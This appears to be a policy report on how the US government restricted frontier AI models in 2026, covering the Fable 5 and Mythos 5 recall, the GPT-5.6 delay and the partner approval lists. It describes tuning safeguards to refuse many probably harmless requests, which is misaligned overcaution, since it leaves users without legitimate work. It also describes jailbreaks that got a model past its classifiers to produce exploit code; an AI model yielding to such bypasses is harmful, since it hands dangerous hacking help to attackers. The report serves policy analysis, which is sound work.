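# Government decisions to restrict frontier AI models: the case against opaque judgement, and the staff, preparation and criteria that would replace it

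## What does it mean for a government to restrict a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time. In June 2026, frontier models included Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from its competitor OpenAI. A government restricts such a model when it stops the developer from releasing it, delays the release, or limits who may use it. It can do this by formal order or by a request that the developer is afraid to refuse.

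Before 2026, the United States had no practice of restricting frontier models. On its first day in office, President Trump's administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). About seventeen months later, the same administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its best models, and within two weeks it had asked OpenAI to hold back its own.

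### What testers look for

Testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. In 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on short "capture-the-flag" hacking puzzles and on simulated cyberattacks that take many steps. The institute found continued improvement on the puzzles and a significant jump on the simulated attacks.

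Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving dangerous help. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Separate classifiers scan each answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer. OpenAI may also review an account across many conversations, because a single exchange often looks the same whether the user is attacking a system or defending it.

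The same model can be released with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the strict cyber and biology safeguards. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model is therefore has to measure both what it can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work.

A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a little help in one situation, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the jailbreak behind the June order was narrow and consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Nobody has built a frontier model that resists every jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report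 pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that safeguards were improving but that every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable. An official therefore learns very little from hearing that someone has jailbroken a model. It is more useful to know the marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available models and tools. Anthropic rested much of its defence on this idea, arguing that publicly available models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. The administration's defenders thought the danger was much more serious.

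In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government unit do this in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The unit also studies versions with the safeguards reduced or removed to see the model's underlying abilities.

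### Who can test and who can order

That unit, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president told every executive agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms still in use on departments' websites. Most of the relevant events happened while the unit was called CAISI.

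CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes technical standards and mostly does not regulate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and leads TRAINS, a taskforce that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes as drawing experts from the defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies. None of these duties includes the power to order anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has any legal duty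 to listen to CAISI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the same department, can give orders. It runs export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It normally makes those rules in public, but it can also write privately to a single company and require a licence for certain transactions, which takes effect immediately. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the June order to Anthropic as one. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

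BIS does not test models itself, though. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that another part of the department, CAISI, handles assessment. He added that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI can test a model but cannot restrict it, and no law obliges BIS to wait for CAISI's results before restricting one.

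A third body, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, does its testing in secret. EO 14409, the executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Under the order, the NSA works with the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those covered by the review. The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that it gives no authority to create a mandatory licence. However, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that developers who decline the review still cannot refuse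 the label.

The NSA is a customer as well as a tester. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adds, from reporting by The New York Times, that the agency was already trying out a version of Mythos on the defences of US military networks and on finding weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that uses a model this way has its own interest in who else gets it and when. That is a reason to have someone else review its tests, though it does not make them wrong.

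The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has a coordinating role. The NSA's director must consult the office before designating a model, and the office can also approach companies itself. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this office and the White House science office made the request to OpenAI in June.

The main counterpart abroad is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which calls itself a research organisation within the British government's science and technology department. It tests leading models before and after release, and it too works by voluntary agreement and cannot block anything. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that arrangement but would not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*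 (2026). UK AISI seems to have more influence than CAISI. Transformer reviewed the technical documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their June models and found that they credited UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is a rough measure, since CAISI does some of its work in classified settings and those results might never appear in public documents.

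### Four ways to hold a model back

A binding order is the simplest kind of restriction to recognise. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, which made the order a recall in practice.

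OpenAI received no order. It wrote on 26 June that it was beginning with a limited preview "at their request", meaning the government's, and that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Formally, it could have refused, but it had just watched a competitor lose two models in an evening. In July, according to S&P Global, Kessler testified that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" against any developer that does not follow the path laid out in EO 14409, and that the industry was by then aware of this. It is hard to call a request voluntary when the government making it has such tools. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation.

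A government objection with less authority behind it may not keep access restricted. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, according to the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. By mid-June, Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Either the White House had dropped its objection by then or the company had gone ahead without its approval.

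A government can also restrict a model more subtly, by controlling who gets to use it early. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI sent the government customers' names, the government gave feedback, and only customers it had cleared could start. Anthropic's models came back in a similar way. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) examines the letter. A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a restricted model before the public can. Whoever approves the list also gives the firms on it a head start, because they can find and fix security flaws in their software with a tool their competitors do not have.

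A government can also put pressure on a developer through its contracts. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax its limits on certain military uses of its models, and Anthropic went to court over it. The dispute was about military use rather than public access, so the designation was not itself a release restriction. But it gives the government leverage over releases, because a developer deciding whether to refuse an informal request about a release will remember what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

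### Opaque, ad hoc or uninformed

The best-known criticism comes from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Two days after the order to Anthropic, he warned in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* (2026) of a near future in which model releases "are judged on vibes by an executive branch with minimal technical talent". "Vibes" here means a general impression rather than a test that somebody could state. Lambert also thought that the jailbreak raised a legitimate, if very narrow, concern, and that Anthropic's years of alarming talk had hastened the intervention.

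His sentence combines complaints that are better treated separately, because a government could fix one without fixing the others.

One complaint is that the decisions are opaque because the government hides its reasons or standards, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Anthropic said that the letter of 12 June contained no specific details of the security concern, and the letter clarified little when Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's essay points out that Commerce had relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models made possible. Also in June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which prompted a letter from Senator Budd (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), although NIST has posted assessments of Chinese models released after that date. In August, the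 administration finished the voluntary framework that EO 14409 called for, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

A decision is ad hoc when no rule or procedure existed beforehand. The test is whether a developer could have known in advance which finding would bring a restriction, and in June it could not. Rozenshtein calls the order to Anthropic "standardless" and notes reports that the government had no plans to treat other models of comparable hacking ability the same way. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained of an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules". Axios' source came closer to describing a principle, saying that the government had stepped in on GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like"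 capability and that this was what now happened with models of that calibre. Even if so, nobody had written that principle down where developers could read it. The lack of a rule also makes it very hard to settle the suspicion that the government was punishing a company it disliked, because there is nothing to show that it treated like cases alike.

Lambert's wording is weakest in the charge that the deciders were uninformed, meaning that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge. The executive branch does have technical talent. Transformer reports that CAISI, though small, is reputed to have some of the best in Washington, and that it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown. Kessler told Congress that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Transformer objects that the testing barely affected the outcome, which came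 from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If that is right, the government had the knowledge but the people who decided made little use of it, and hiring more experts would not be enough to fix that.

A decision can have only one of these faults. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers to notify the government when they trained a model above a certain size. Suppose a government banned models above such a size. The rule would be public and fixed in advance, but an official could apply it without knowing what the model could do. Or suppose an agency published a careful test report and then blocked the model over a result that no rule had marked as disqualifying. That decision would be open and expert, but still ad hoc.

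The case currently at issue is classified testing. Suppose NSA analysts test a new model on a secret set of hacking tasks and find that it crosses a threshold set beforehand. The government asks for a delay and tells the developer only the result. This decision is opaque, and the developer cannot contest it, but it is neither ad hoc nor uninformed. Outsiders would have to take it on trust that the decision is informed. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page credits the agency with "deep technical expertise", which may well be true, but a developer cannot check this against a benchmark it cannot see.

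## What did the US government restrict in 2026, and on what evidence?

Between April and July 2026, the US government intervened four times to control who could use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It objected to giving more users access to Mythos Preview, barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 slowly, and then reportedly began approving the companies' early-access lists. Each time, the main worry was the models' hacking ability. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most drastic of the four, was based largely on one company's report, and the two sides disagree about what that report proved.

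### The objection to a wider Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself imposed the first limit on Mythos. When it unveiled Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. These companies use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026), Anthropic thought the model was so good at exploiting such flaws that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure.

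Later that month Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House told the company it opposed the plan. An administration official confirmed this anonymously to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House objected on grounds of security and computing power. The concern about computing power is puzzling as a matter of public safety, but would make more sense if officials feared that new customers would leave less capacity for the government, since federal agencies had begun testing Mythos themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson responded in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more parties.

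The White House objected without using a legal instrument, and if it based the objection on a test, officials did not publish it. The objection did not last long. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple and Cisco, had Mythos by early June.

Officials first threatened export controls around the start of June, over a different worry about Mythos. According to the White House, they had learned that Anthropic had made the model available to an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios reported the threat, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, an issue of his AI newsletter. Officials were therefore already considering export controls before the public could use Fable 5.

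### From launch to recall in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after the president signed EO 14409. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that the government had not objected. Officials did expect the company to behave well after the release. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had plainly told Anthropic they would treat the launch as the order's first test (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

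On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials and shared a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal traced the order to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power, as Rozenshtein notes. It therefore stood to lose from a recall, which makes it hard to dismiss its warning as commercially motivated. Mowshowitz, who thought the order foolish, admitted that he did not understand why Jassy had called.

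It is unclear how many other companies had evidence of their own. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Six independent discoveries would be strong evidence of a weak safeguard, much stronger than six phone calls about one report.

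Officials first asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon on Friday, and he was on the phone within an hour and fifteen minutes, according to a person close to the company. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company was told on a 1 p.m. call to roll back both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Amodei then took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., less than a day after Amazon's first call.

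### What the bypass proved

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, set out the government's case in a public statement, which Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter, thezvi. Sacks wrote that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities get them. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon, and he did not see how it could now treat a jailbreak that let people use such a weapon as less than serious. He said the administration acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on the market as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

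Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that the method had exposed a few minor flaws, all already known. It gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after spending two weeks going through the report with Amazon and the government. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's 12 June reply had not mentioned that code. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

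The company ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but they are the most specific evidence either side has offered. They indicate that the outputs in Amazon's report added almost nothing to what anyone could already get, so they posed very little additional risk.

The comparison does not show what more the same method could have unlocked. To find out, testers would have to apply it to offensive hacking tasks that only Mythos-class models can do and see whether Fable completed them. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos, while officials, according to Fox Business, say it exposed all of them. These claims cannot both be true, and neither side has published a test that would show which is right.

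Anthropic says it tunes its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these extra refusals a safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore have obtained only help with routine defensive work that the system normally blocks out of caution. If Amazon's researchers got no further than that, they showed that the classifiers could be bypassed, but not whether doing so gave access to the model's dangerous abilities.

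The company has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's method scores low on the first criterion if Anthropic's test results are correct. The dispute over whether the method was "serious" is mostly about the second criterion.

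Britain's testing gives some support to the government's worry. Mowshowitz pointed out in thezvi that, according to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable, UK AISI had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and reported progress towards a universal one. Anthropic answered the general worry by saying that thousands of hours of attempts by the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own teams had not yet produced a universal jailbreak, though it conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. An official who knew this on 12 June had good reason to watch Fable closely. But Sacks treated Amazon's finding as a universal jailbreak, and he cited nothing that established it was one.

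Sacks also wrote that any vulnerability, "big or small", was Anthropic's responsibility to patch. Since nobody can build a model without vulnerabilities, every developer would fail this standard, including OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 could reproduce the outputs in the report and stayed on sale throughout. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it quite plausible that Anthropic had rushed the Fable launch, but much harder to argue that Fable was clearly too dangerous while GPT-5.5 was clearly fine.

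The remedy also fit the complaint poorly, whether or not export law allowed it. A ban on foreign nationals, taken literally, would have left the bypass open to every American user. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and which Anthropic had given only to a small number of trusted partners. A fear of Chinese access would explain the remedy better. The Financial Times, The Verge and Semafor carried a claim that the White House had learned of a China-linked group using Mythos, though Mowshowitz suspected a mix-up with the incident that had prompted the earlier threat. Sacks did not mention the claim among the government's reasons.

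### Whether Anthropic refused

Sacks wrote that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. These accounts directly conflict only on the fix. White House and administration officials told reporters that Amodei had pushed back, asked for more time and information, and made no commitment to pull the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". So Amodei declined to withdraw Fable that afternoon. Whether he refused to fix the jailbreak is less clear, because Anthropic says the government had not given it the details. By that evening the company had reviewed a report that it believed to be the source of the alarm, but it said the government itself had offered only verbal evidence.

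The sides also disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to comply. A senior White House official called the order a "last resort" that followed hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said officials had not begged, only declared a 90-minute deadline. The letter came nearly three hours after that deadline would have expired, so officials apparently kept talking, but the whole exchange still took one afternoon. Officials also claimed that the company had told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and the journalist Ashlee Vance, who was reporting at its headquarters that day, backed the denial.

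Officials later talked about Anthropic's behavior at least as much as about its model. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and complained of a "lack of seriousness". Another official said, "They screwed us." Sacks denied that the controls were linked to the Pentagon's earlier fight with the company, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the Pentagon's break with Anthropic during the same days.

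Part of the evidence for the order was therefore an impression of the company that senior officials formed over a few phone calls, which no evaluation of the model could have confirmed or refuted. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite. A regulator can reasonably care whether a company responds to warnings, especially if it cannot judge the technical danger for itself.

### What CAISI tested

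The government's own testers seem to have had little to do with the decision. CAISI had apparently examined the model days earlier, and its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved. It repeats Politico's list of the officials who weighed in on the White House's first response: Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler and three White House staff members. Fall is not on the list. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, three days after the order.

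Kessler told Congress that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks. That could be true if CAISI's earlier test found something alarming, but the government has not published that test. Mowshowitz wrote that weekend that he would be much more inclined to believe there was a serious threat if CAISI's head had consulted his team and concluded that access needed restricting.

The only reported finding from CAISI counts against the recall. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards in place at launch and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's best-qualified testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness was the reason for the recall. But this is Anthropic's account, and testers can consider safeguards very strong and still want one flaw fixed.

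### How the models came back

The government let Mythos 5 return first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its efforts to address the risks had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could release the model to certain trusted partners. Anthropic described these as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. This order makes sense if what matters is who uses the models, because the government had approved every organisation on the Mythos list, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

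Wingrove and Metz reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials during these weeks, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. According to Transformer, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Bessent had taken the opposite position on 12 June. His reversal is some sign that officials had come to see the drawbacks of keeping a leading American model switched off, or that they thought they had made their point.

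Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". The commitments included giving the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, telling it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint research.

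How much the 18 days improved safety depends on who is right about the bypass. If Anthropic is right, it patched a harmless trick and made its model slightly more annoying to use. The government would reply that a developer which had called the problem trivial fixed it within weeks once it had to, and now shares much more with federal testers. Both accounts could be true. The restriction also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Chatham House recounts, for example, that the European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it a few days later.

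### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the Fable dispute was over. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI knew that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 customers.

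Axios called the White House's request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also spoke to Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told his staff officials were approving access "customer by customer". Altman began his public announcement on 26 June with "Bad news" and explained that OpenAI had planned an open launch, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

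This time the stated reasons were the model's ability, which a source described to Axios as "Mythos-like", and a wish to confirm that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. No one had reported a broken safeguard. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI reported that its top model, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its own safety rules. It also acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

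That is a better basis for a short delay than the government had in the Fable case, since testers can measure a model's ability before launch. The case for delay is weaker for the two cheaper models that OpenAI held back along with Sol. OpenAI said the middle model, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public. But all three improved strongly on hacking tests when given more time to reason, so officials may have had grounds for treating them alike.

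CAISI had a clearer role in this case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it did more testing during the preview, and that OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had told OpenAI it could release GPT-5.6. The model reached the public two days later, 13 days after the limited preview began. The government did not announce what CAISI had found or what result would have stopped the release.

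The White House denied having cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions on timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies. The official was right about the text of EO 14409, but the statement is hard to reconcile with what others in the administration were doing. A week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI had also just spent two weeks submitting its customers' names to the government.

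The GPT-5.6 case makes it less likely that the government acted only out of hostility to Anthropic, because within two weeks it had also restricted OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, over similar abilities. It still treated Anthropic more harshly, ordering a recall with an afternoon's notice, whereas it spoke to OpenAI in advance and asked only for a delay. But OpenAI had agreed to what officials asked and Amodei had not, so the two cases don't show whether the government would have been more lenient with Anthropic if it had been more compliant.

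### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The administration launched a programme called Gold Eagle on 14 July (the date given by the law firm Steptoe). The White House (2026) described it as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It collects reports of flaws from different industries, ranks them by urgency, coordinates the checks and helps organisations patch them faster, using frontier models. The announcement does not mention deciding who may use those models.

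Three days later CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations got early access to frontier models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of a similar programme, Daybreak. Both lists would now need explicit government approval. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of the process. An official responded that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

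The claim about Gold Eagle rests on anonymous sources and deserves some caution. There is much stronger evidence that the government had begun to approve partner lists. On 26 June, officials approved the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 and the first customers for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on adding more Glasswing partners. The official's denial does not really contradict this, because approving the customers for an early version is different from approving a release, though the difference is small for a company that wants the model early.

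This restriction also needed less evidence than the earlier ones. In June the government had to point to a jailbreak or to the abilities of a particular model. An approval list also covers future models, and an official can leave a company off it without finding anything wrong with its model. It was also unclear what got a company onto the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America and reported much confusion about it.

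Even Sacks, who a month earlier had been the most prominent defender of the order against Fable, had become uneasy about where the restrictions were heading. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that America would lose the AI race if it got bogged down in rules that the rest of the world ignored.

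### Releases since August

On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met at the White House and agreed to the voluntary review framework that EO 14409 had called for. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and in October Conner was still asking which models it covered. As a result, outsiders can no longer easily tell whether the government was involved when a developer delays a model.

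It is unclear what part, if any, the government played in the pause and phased release of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the model triggered safety protocols and went on hold about a month before its release. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) dates the start of the rollout to 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation. The pause and phased launch resemble what happened to GPT-5.6 in June, but a developer can also do both for its own reasons.

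At the end of September OpenAI pulled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1, after widespread security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). This too looks like the company's decision, with no sign of a government order or request. Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out in the autumn, so the government did not block them in the end, but it could have reviewed them privately or delayed them briefly without the release dates showing it.

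| Case | Who decided | Instrument | Evidence and stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos Preview | White House | Informal objection | Security and computing power; no published test | Late April to early June at most |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, with White House and Treasury officials | Export-control letter | Amazon's report of a bypass, and Anthropic's response to it; Anthropic disputes both | Mythos 5: 14 days for approved US partners. Fable 5: 18 days |
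| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices, with Commerce involved | Request | "Mythos-like" hacking ability; CAISI tested during the preview | 13 days |
| Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists | White House, according to CNBC's sources | Approval of early users; officially voluntary | General security concern, with no finding about a particular model | From July, with no announced end |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI; government role unclear | Pause, then phased rollout | The model triggered safety protocols | About a month before rollout |

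## Does dismissing a risk lead to abrupt and unpredictable intervention?

Some critics blame the disorder of June 2026 on the years before it. If officials insist that a technology poses no serious risk, they have no reason to prepare for one, and when they change their minds they have to improvise. Zvi Mowshowitz has argued this at the greatest length, first in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, an issue of his newsletter from May 2026, and again in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, which he wrote in June. ("Prior restraint" means having to get permission before publishing something.) His argument has five steps:

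1. Officials decide that a risk is imaginary or remote, and treat people who warn about it as alarmists.
2. As a result, nobody in government hires testers, writes rules or arranges to get information from developers.
3. The models keep improving anyway.
4. Something happens that convinces officials the danger is real.
5. They feel they must act at once, so they use whatever legal power they already have, whether or not it fits.

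Mowshowitz gives two further reasons why the second step is hard to avoid. First, nobody can time the preparation well. When a technology improves exponentially, he writes, "your choices are too early or too late", and rules that come too early look foolish. Second, opponents attacked the groups that drafted model bills so fiercely, merely for suggesting what a review system might look like, that no thoughtful design was available when the White House wanted one.

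A late start can explain why an intervention is abrupt, but its unpredictability comes from the lack of a rule. If a government had announced in 2024 that it would suspend any model that passed a certain hacking test, a suspension in 2026 could still have come within hours, but developers would have known what would trigger it.

### How far officials dismissed the risk

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. Mowshowitz wrote at the time that the bill mostly asked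 companies to have a policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill.

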